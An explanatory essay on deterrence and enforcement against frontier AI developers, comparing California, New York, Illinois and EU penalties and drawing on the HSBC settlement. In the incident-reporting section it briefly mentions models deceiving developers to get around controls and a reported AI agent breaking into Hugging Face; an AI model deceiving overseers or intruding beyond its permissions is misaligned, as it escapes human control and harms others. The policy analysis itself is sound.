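# Can regulators credibly punish frontier AI companies that break safety rules?

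## What makes a threat of punishment credible

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several governments now require them to manage the risk that a model causes a catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises, require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Illinois and the European Union have their own laws. Each of these laws covers companies above its own threshold of computing power or revenue.

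A threat of punishment deters companies from breaking a safety rule if the expected punishment outweighs the expected gain. The threat must also be credible, which means that the regulator is able to carry it out and would still choose to do so after a company has broken the rule. Most regulators get some of their credibility from overseeing many businesses. A city with four thousand restaurants can close one for a filthy kitchen with little effect on the public. A government that relies on three or four AI developers for its armed forces or its lead over a rival country would be harmed by losing any one of them. The developers know this, which makes a threat to close one less credible.

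### The expected penalty

The modern theory starts with the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: people offend if they expect to do better by offending than by spending the same time and money on something else. The analysis covers tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. For a firm that weighs only money it comes down to one line. Let G be the gain from the violation, p the chance of punishment and F the penalty. Breaking the rule is worth G − p × F on average, so the firm complies when

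p × F ≥ G.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could gain $500 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it promised, and that the chance of punishment is one in four. To deter the release, the fine must be at least $500 million ÷ 0.25, or $2 billion. A $500 million fine would have an expected cost of only $125 million, leaving the company $375 million ahead on average. This assumes that the company keeps its gain. If a court also took back the $500 million, a fine of $1.5 billion would be enough, bringing the total to the same $2 billion.

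Regulators seldom know what a violator stood to gain. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, bases the fine on the harm instead. The socially optimal fine is h/p, the harm divided by the chance of punishment, a formula the survey traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a company breaks a safety rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses. Hardly any private gain is that large when a violation risks a catastrophe, so the fine works as a prohibition, provided that somebody can pay it.

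A larger fine may not make up for a lower chance of punishment. In theory, a state could halve the chance, double the fine and deter a money-minded firm just as well at less expense. But Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the likelihood of punishment matters more than changing its severity, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that deterrence depends on the likelihood the offender perceives. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* describes companies as less sensitive to legal threats than the classic model suggests.

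A statutory cap on penalties weakens the threat more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. With that cap, the expected cost in the example drops to $250,000, one two-thousandth of the gain. Better detection would not solve this, because even a company certain of punishment would pay only $1 million for a gain of $500 million.

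The size of the penalty then depends on how a court counts violations. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the court must count 2,000 violations for the maximum expected penalty to match the company's gain. If each day of non-compliance is a separate violation, that would take about five and a half years, and the penalty for a short breach would be trivial. If each affected customer counts as a violation, a popular product would pass 2,000 within minutes of release. A million customers would bring the maximum to $1 trillion, which no judge would award, so the court would instead set whatever penalty it thought reasonable.

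*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to a data-protection law with penalties in Indian rupees. It adds the company's loss of reputation, L, to the fine, so that a company complies when the cost of compliance is below p × (F + L). With a compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, p needs to be only about 3%. The fine is large enough, and the weak point is the regulator's capacity to catch violators. In the capped AI example, L would need to be just under $2 billion, so nearly all of the deterrence would have to come from the loss of reputation.

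### Fines that a company cannot pay

Even without a ceiling on fines, a company can't pay more than it has. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee 1981) introduced the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to deter a company exceeds its resources. Suppose a corporation worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% risk of being caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million, which the corporation couldn't pay, so the threat would deter it no more than a $10 million fine. An individual in the same position would still fear prison, but a corporation can't be imprisoned.

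How often the trap arises depends on how easily companies can hide violations. Coffee thought most corporate crime was very easy to hide, and safety violations easier to hide than price-fixing. Price-fixing requires several companies and many people who know about it, while a safety violation can stay inside one firm and often involves a judgment call that the participants can rationalize as legitimate. An AI developer's decision to skip or soften a safety test would fit that description well.

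Even the largest developers may be unable to pay a fine big enough to deter them. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion when Leicht examined its political position in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. If it could pay that much, a fine could deter it from a violation worth $500 million unless the chance of punishment fell below one in a thousand. But a valuation is an estimate of future profits, and a crippling fine would shrink it. The company also could not count on borrowing the money. Coffee observed that lenders are reluctant to finance the penalty of a firm that a court has just convicted. The gain from a violation may also be much larger than $500 million. If being first to market with a new model were worth $30 billion and the chance of punishment were 5%, the fine would have to be $600 billion, which is more than OpenAI's valuation.

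Even certain punishment may deter a company too little if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

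A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little financial reason to prevent it. For example, if a developer has $500 billion to lose, a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $700 million, a developer that weighs only money will not take it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this idea to frontier AI. It stresses that even large firms can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe, and reports strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental liability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that after an existential catastrophe, no legal system would survive to collect anything beyond the collateral a developer had already posted.

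Compulsory insurance, one of the remedies Shavell considered, makes the company pay in advance for expected losses. It improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. Otherwise it can make the company more careless, because the insurer's money is at risk instead of its own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may keep firms with few assets out of the market even when they should be allowed in.

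A more promising approach for AI is to punish dangerous conduct without waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. A fine for using the tank can be much smaller than a fine for a spill and deter equally well, because most substandard tanks never leak. A law that penalises a developer for departing from its safety framework works the same way. The necessary fine can be small enough for the company to pay, but the regulator must be able to recognise dangerous conduct before it causes harm.

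### Punishment that also hurts the state

So far we have assumed that the state automatically fines every violator it catches. In practice, officials decide whether to punish after the violation has already caused harm or created risk. This is the commitment problem, which a two-step game illustrates. First, the company complies or violates. If it violates, the state, which in this version always finds out, either punishes it or lets the violation pass. The payoffs below are invented, in millions of dollars.

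| Outcome | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| The company complies | 0 | 0 |
| The company violates and the state lets it pass | +500 | −300 |
| The company violates and the state punishes | −1,500 | −700 |

The company's −1,500 is its $500 million gain minus a $2 billion fine. The state loses 300 from the violation whether or not it punishes the company. If it does, it loses another 600 through disrupted services, lost jobs and a weaker position against foreign rivals, but gains 200 from greater respect for the law. The state's column leaves out the fine, on the usual assumption that it only moves money from shareholders to the treasury.

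Such a game can be solved by starting with the last move. Once the violation has happened, the state gets −300 if it lets the violation pass and −700 if it punishes, so it lets it pass. The company foresees this and violates, because it gets +500 from an unpunished violation and 0 from complying. Raising the fine to $20 billion makes no difference, since it only changes the company's payoff if the state punishes, which the state still won't do. The state would have done better if it could have committed in advance to punishing.

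Real companies are less sure what the state will do, and this uncertainty affects the fine that Becker's formula requires. The chance of punishment is the chance that the state finds out about a violation multiplied by the chance that it then acts. The one-in-four chance in the earlier example could be one half times one half. If the company came to believe that the state would act on only one in twenty of the violations it discovered, the necessary fine would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, and a fine that large would probably make the state still more hesitant.

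Coffee described this hesitation in American courts and called it nullification. After the electrical-equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and the largest, General Electric's, was 0.1% of its profit. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum antitrust fine was $50,000 per count, the Justice Department asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases it won. Coffee's explanation was that severe fines also hurt shareholders, creditors, workers and customers who did nothing wrong, and that judges can foresee this. The defendant can also draw attention to these harms by warning politicians and unions of plant closures. In a 1979 case, the Federal Trade Commission accepted an outcome it had already obtained an injunction to prevent, because 1,500 workers had been laid off.

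Officials may also have a more respectable reason to hesitate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no system of governance can eliminate risk, so regulators struggle to justify harsh penalties for an isolated failure.

Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail, because its ties to the stock market, other companies and foreign governments make withdrawing support from it more damaging. Leicht is writing about bailouts, but a state that cannot let a company fail will also be slow to impose a fine that would bankrupt it. Leicht doubts that this protection is very strong, because OpenAI employs comparatively few people, others could use its data centres and staff, and AI is unpopular with voters. A government may need AI without needing OpenAI in particular, although Leicht concedes that the failure of one AI company could bring down the others.

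Some recent evidence suggests that a state can do without a particular developer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the US Defense Department was fast-tracking its migration away from the company. Two weeks later, a federal court upheld the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. This was a procurement dispute, so it is only weak evidence of willingness to enforce safety law. But it does suggest that the 600 in the table may be too high when a competitor can take over the work. If the figure were 100, punishing would leave the state at −200, which is better than the −300 from not punishing, and the company would comply. Having few companies also helps in one respect. Each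 watches how the state treats the others, so a single act of enforcement has more effect than it would among four thousand restaurants.

### The tools of enforcement and four tests

A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties for disobedience. The California Attorney General seeks both against OpenAI in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The injunction matters because the California and New York AI laws do not themselves let regulators halt the deployment of a model, according to the legal publication Just Security.

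In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges and drop them later if the company meets set conditions. Coffee, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, says such leniency shows that the system has become "all carrots and no sticks". Polinsky and Shavell argue that settlements in general weaken deterrence unless the state raises penalties to compensate, because a company signs only if the deal is better for it than the punishment it expected. A settlement may also place an outside monitor in the company to check and report on its compliance. A good monitor raises p, Becker's probability of punishment, for the next violation.

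Personal liability means fines, bans or prison for individual managers rather than the company. The case for it is that a crime may be a bad bet for the company but a good one for the manager. Coffee imagined a manager who faces a 40% risk that the authorities catch the company if it breaks the law, and a 50% risk of dismissal for missing a profit target if it obeys the law. However, in getAbstract Journal's *The Prosecutor's Role Has Been Minimized*, an interview about the 2008 financial crisis, Coffee said that decisions in a very large firm are so diffuse that prosecutors struggle to attribute them to anyone.

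Whatever the tool, a threat can fail at four points, and each gives a test to apply to every case of enforcement:

1. Did anyone detect the violation? A regulator who learns of it only from the company, or from a victim, has little control over p.
2. Did the sanction outweigh the gain? The comparison has to include the chance of escaping punishment, so a fine that merely equals the profit fails.
3. Did the state carry it out? Announced penalties can shrink on appeal or in a settlement, and a ban may come with exceptions.
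4. Did conduct change? This is the hardest to establish, because a company may change course for commercial reasons in the same year that it pays a fine.

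## The penalties that frontier AI developers now face

Four laws now set penalties for frontier AI developers that mismanage catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU penalty clause from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

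| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces penalties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Same as California | Same as California | All providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Violations | Missing or inadequate documents; misleading statements about risk; unreported incidents; departing from one's own safety framework | Same as California, plus operating without a filed disclosure statement | Same as New York, but the framework duty starts in 2028 | Breaching the Act's duties; withholding information; refusing access to a model; ignoring an order |
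| Who may act | Attorney General | Attorney General; a financial services office for filing failures | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for filing failures | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for filing failures | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
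| Can the regulator stop a model? | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Penalties for executives | None | None | None | None |

The three state laws share most of their wording, and all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The EU Act covers more companies. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in models above 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), a tenth of the American threshold.

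The most important violation in the state laws is a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Because the developer writes that document, it largely controls what counts as a breach. A regulator could clearly show that a company had broken a promise to run ten named tests before every release, but would struggle to show that it had broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach it. A developer can also lawfully weaken a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Heavier penalties might therefore lead companies to write vaguer frameworks as well as to be more careful.

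None of the four laws penalizes individual executives. The state penalties apply to the "large frontier developer" and the EU fines to the "provider", so a manager who orders a release in breach of the framework faces no personal penalty under these provisions. Illinois comes closest to holding individuals accountable, because auditors there must assess whether the developer has designated senior people to implement its controls and given them enough authority to do so. Those people face no personal penalty either, but the audit would leave a record of who was responsible, which prosecutors of large firms usually lack.

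Smaller developers also avoid penalties. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents to California and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

Only the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the order covers only the EU market. A developer that ignored it would face the same 3% fine. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This falls short of a safety licence because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than evidence of safety. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day. SB 53 leaves other state laws in place, so California's Attorney General can still ask a court for an injunction under them, as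 in the case against OpenAI. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a developer that sells to the armed forces may be partly exempt.

### The maximum penalties against company revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation equals about half an hour of revenue, and a year of $1,000 daily penalties equals about four minutes. For a company that only just qualifies, with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is more than 17 hours of revenue, so the American caps weigh least on the largest developers.

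The penalties are also small compared with the harm that the laws are meant to prevent. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises the chance of a $1 billion accident, about the smallest that California's law counts as a catastrophe, by one in a thousand. The expected harm is $1 million. If the chance of punishment is one in four, Bentham's formula gives a fine of $4 million, which is four times California's maximum for one violation. Counting many violations would raise the total, and New York's higher rate for repeat violations would raise it further. In the earlier example of a $500 million gain, a New York court would need to find about 670 violations to deter the company, compared with 2,000 in California.

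The maximum EU fine is 3% of a developer's annual revenue, or about eleven days of sales, so it grows with the company. On annualised revenue of $50 billion, it would be $1.5 billion. But annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the Commission calculates the fine from the previous financial year's turnover. For a decision taken in 2026, it would use turnover for 2025, which OpenAI projected at $13 billion. The maximum would then be about $390 million, or less than three days of sales at the current rate. Even if a fine of that size were certain, it would not outweigh a gain of $500 million.

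A later decision would allow a larger EU fine. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter. If its 2026 revenue is between $30 billion and $40 billion, the maximum EU fine for a decision in 2027 will be between $900 million and $1.2 billion. Delay usually weakens a threat of punishment, but when a company is growing this fast, it also raises the EU maximum, while the American caps stay the same.

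Google faces a much larger potential fine for the same conduct, because its parent company's turnover includes search and advertising. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion. A fine of that size would deter a violation worth $500 million even if the chance of punishment were about one in twenty. It is uncertain whether the Commission would ever impose the maximum. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision and has unlimited jurisdiction over the penalties (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 169*), so it can reduce a fine as well as cancel it.

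### How a regulator would learn of a violation

Under the American laws, most of the information comes from the developers themselves. Each state requires them to report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
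- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers a near miss. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under these provisions until somebody was hurt. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a recent case in which an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Soares mentions no deaths or injuries. The definition would probably cover such an intrusion only if the models had also deceived OpenAI to escape its controls.

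California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three states. California developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, although only the Attorney General can sue. Illinois developers must report to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, which seems the better arrangement.

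A developer with something to hide has little reason to report an incident promptly. In California, concealing an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million, the same as the maximum for the breach that caused it, while reporting it may give the state evidence of that breach. California does make reporting less risky by keeping the reports out of public records, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But this also keeps customers and investors from punishing the company, because they cannot tell which one had the incident.

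Employees are the obvious check on a company that stays silent. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard. It must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court may also order temporary relief, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence.

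The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It applies only to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Illinois has similar rules. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

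A dispute at OpenAI shows why the list of protected recipients matters. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company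 had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right, but if Korbak's is accurate, SB 53's special protection might not have applied, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor a superior. Researchers at these companies talk to evaluators far more often than to an attorney general. Whatever OpenAI's reason for acting, a researcher who believes that a colleague lost a job for speaking to outsiders will be slower to speak to anyone, including the state, which makes violations harder to detect.

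Independent audits would make regulators less dependent on the company's candour, but only Illinois requires them. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the framework rules. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, may forbid copying or note-taking, and sends the state a redacted report. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The audits still make detection meaningfully more likely, because the auditor must describe every material deviation. A developer that could easily hide a skipped test from the Attorney General would find it harder to hide from an auditor who had the test schedule.

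The European Commission can demand documents from a developer without waiting for anyone to come forward. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to source code where necessary. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the text of Article 101 applies the full 3% maximum to those refusals. The difference matters because a developer would often do better to stay silent if the fine for silence were lower than the fine for the violation. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules for evaluations and fines.

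The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office is small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argued to Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, and it helps that there are so few developers, because about 35 enforcement staff could get to know five or six companies quite well but could not oversee thousands.

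Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can also expect fewer information requests from regulators than those that have not, such as Meta. This rewards cooperation, but a developer could sign mainly to get lighter scrutiny.

### Whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe

None of the American penalties would significantly affect a large developer's finances, but damages after a catastrophe might. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not merely by what was customary, so even voluntary safety standards can carry legal weight. If a company ignored its own published framework, that would help victims argue that it was negligent.

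In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the December 2025 paper that applied the idea of judgment-proof firms to AI, Cristian Trout examined whether developers could pay such damages. Trout used $20 billion as the threshold because it is roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the start-ups probably could not. Their assets are mostly software, reputation and staff, which are hard to turn into cash in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave. Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, but only if investors were not scared off.

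Those assessments rest on figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion and OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion. OpenAI is now much larger, but it isn't obviously more financially secure. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue. A company that must finance losses of more than $20 billion every six months could perhaps finance a $20 billion court judgment too, but it would have to raise the money just after a disaster, when investors would have the most reason to refuse.

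The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. Every large developer could probably pay for a $1 billion accident, the threshold at which the state laws classify damage as catastrophic, but even Alphabet's net assets would not cover $1 trillion in damages. Trout's $20 billion figure measures what insurers can bear, not what a catastrophe would cost. Kierans and colleagues note that since 1957, American law has capped a nuclear operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry. A nuclear accident could likewise cause more harm than that insurance covers.

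Trout nevertheless concluded that an inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care, a surprising result given that Trout had earlier argued the opposite. Trout thinks the race for market share matters more, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence, and Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has an interest in the subject. But it fits the way start-ups behave, since a founder who expects to lose everything by falling behind will not worry much about a lawsuit that may never come. If Trout is right, making developers able to pay would not be enough, and a penalty would have to take away what they gain by being first.

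### Legal delay and the pace of AI

A developer quickly collects the gain from breaking a rule, while a penalty can take years. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. Christoph notes that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. A fine under the AI Act would take even longer if the developer appealed.

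A court that rules on a model after two years will almost certainly be ruling on one that its developer has already replaced. METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that pace, they grow about tenfold during a one-year case and a hundredfold during a two-year case. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The trend may slow, and a longer time horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous.

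Delay weakens a fine less than it weakens an order. A developer that expects to pay $1 billion in two years still has a reason to comply today, if it believes that the fine will come. An order to withdraw a model has little effect once customers have moved to its successor, so the Commission would have to use that power within weeks or months, probably before it had proved a violation to a court's satisfaction. Delay also makes the slower methods of detection less useful. If METR's trend continues until January 2028, the models that Illinois's first auditors encounter will be able to handle tasks about twelve times as long as today's models can.

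## Banks: the HSBC settlement, outside monitors and limits on growth

In 2012 the US government faced a situation much like the two-step game described earlier, in which a state catches a violator and then finds that punishing it would do too much harm. The violator was HSBC, a London bank with a large American subsidiary. From 2006 to 2010 the subsidiary had far too few people checking for money laundering. It kept Mexico in its lowest risk category until at least 2009, and so failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. The wider group also let through about $660 million in payments that US sanctions prohibited, partly by deleting the names of countries such as Iran from payment messages.

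These figures come from the Justice Department's settlement announcement, *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Compliance officers at HSBC's American bank objected repeatedly to the payment practices from 2001 onwards. In 2003 the group's own head of compliance acknowledged that altering the messages could expose HSBC to legal action, but affiliates kept doing it for three more years.

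On 11 December 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.92 billion in all. Prosecutors filed four felony charges but put them on hold for five years under a deferred prosecution agreement. HSBC admitted the facts without pleading guilty, and prosecutors charged no executive or employee. The bank had already replaced almost all of its senior management and clawed back bonuses from its most senior compliance officers. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, also announced a monitor and promised "strict oversight" for the full five years.

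One analyst quoted in *Rolling Stone* put the penalty at about five weeks of the bank's income, and *The Economist* noted that HSBC's share price rose on the day. Some of the rise probably reflected relief that the uncertainty had ended, but investors plainly didn't expect the penalty to do the bank lasting damage.

### The warnings before the settlement

The fullest account of why prosecutors settled is *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee. It is a partisan document about a Democratic administration's Justice Department, and the committee never formally adopted it. It relies on Treasury emails because the Justice Department did not hand over its own records. But it quotes the emails at length, and the sequence of events is fairly clear.

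On 4 September 2012 the head of the department's money-laundering section told other agencies that it might seek a guilty plea from HSBC. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, with a copy to the Treasury Secretary, to warn that prosecuting a bank of HSBC's importance could spread financial panic, particularly in Europe and Asia. The next day the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, said that a conviction would require it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. Britain's bank regulator replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a "global financial disaster".

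Prosecutors then stopped joining the agencies' weekly calls. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder attended a meeting with HSBC's executives. The department offered them a deferred prosecution agreement on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, with a deadline a week away. HSBC missed the deadline by almost a month and apparently won significant changes to the terms.

In March 2013 Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". In May he said the remark had been misunderstood and that banks were "not too big to jail". House Financial Services Committee Republican staff take the emails as proof that HSBC was not prosecuted because of fear for the financial system. That seems the most likely explanation, though the emails record what Treasury officials heard rather than what Holder thought.

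Little evidence supported the forecast that prosecuting HSBC would cause a disaster. A Treasury official testified that the Justice Department had asked about the likely effect of a criminal case and that the Treasury had said it could offer no meaningful assessment. The strongest warnings came from HSBC's home government and home regulator, which had good reason to protect it. They feared that HSBC would lose its US charter after a conviction, but the US government controlled that outcome, since the OCC was not required to revoke the charter. The government could have tried to resolve whether the OCC would revoke it before deciding whether to prosecute.

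A state regulator also influenced the HSBC settlement. In August 2012, New York's financial regulator reached its own settlement with another British bank, Standard Chartered. According to the Treasury emails, federal agencies then worked at "alarming speed" to finish the HSBC case before New York could act. When punishing a large company harms the country, a single state bears only a small share of the harm, so its regulator's threats can be more believable than the federal government's. California or New York could likewise make more believable threats against an AI developer that the federal government depends on.

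### Arthur Andersen and the fear of killing a company

Prosecutors' caution dated from the case against Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted it for obstructing justice, after its staff had destroyed documents about the collapsed energy company Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions.

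Many prosecutors concluded that an indictment can destroy a company before any court has finally decided whether it is guilty. Andersen was unusually fragile, though. An auditor's business depends on its reputation for honesty, and Securities and Exchange Commission rules barred a convicted felon from auditing public companies. Clients had also begun to leave before the indictment because of Enron and earlier scandals.

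Gabriel Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, studied the publicly traded companies that federal courts convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. This is good evidence against the claim that conviction usually destroys a company. It is weaker evidence about HSBC, because prosecutors choose which convictions to seek, and they probably offered deferred prosecution agreements to the companies they thought most likely to collapse.

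Later cases test the point better. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland followed in 2015. Regulators let all of them keep operating, and no panic followed. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, but for other reasons. New York's regulator suspended some of BNP's dollar-clearing business for a year, which hurt the bank without closing it. So the financial system could withstand the conviction of a very large bank, as long as the authorities decided beforehand what would happen to its licence.

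An AI developer holds no charter, and a conviction would not automatically end its right to train or sell models. The greater risk would be losing customers and government contracts. Andersen is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to OpenAI or Google, although a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

### How a monitorship works

HSBC's monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former Manhattan prosecutor. Under the Justice Department's usual procedure, the company nominates several candidates and the department accepts one or asks for more names. The company pays the monitor and a supporting team, which for a global bank may include lawyers, accountants and former investigators. The monitor and team can inspect records, test systems and interview staff. The monitor writes periodic reports with recommendations, and the company must adopt each one or propose an alternative. The reports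 go to the company, the prosecutors and often the company's regulators, and normally to nobody else.

This arrangement gives monitors a reason to be lenient. They mostly come from firms that want to be nominated again, and a company will not nominate someone known for being impossible to satisfy. Prosecutors' power to reject candidates limits this problem, as does a monitor's wish to be trusted by prosecutors in later cases.

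Cherkasky doesn't seem to have been a lenient monitor. His first annual report was about 1,000 pages long. According to a summary that prosecutors filed in April 2015, the bank had made progress, but too slowly, and managers in its American investment-banking business had fought back against critical findings by HSBC's own auditors. HSBC disclosed in its annual report for 2016 that the monitor had significant concerns about the pace of progress and about instances of potential financial crime.

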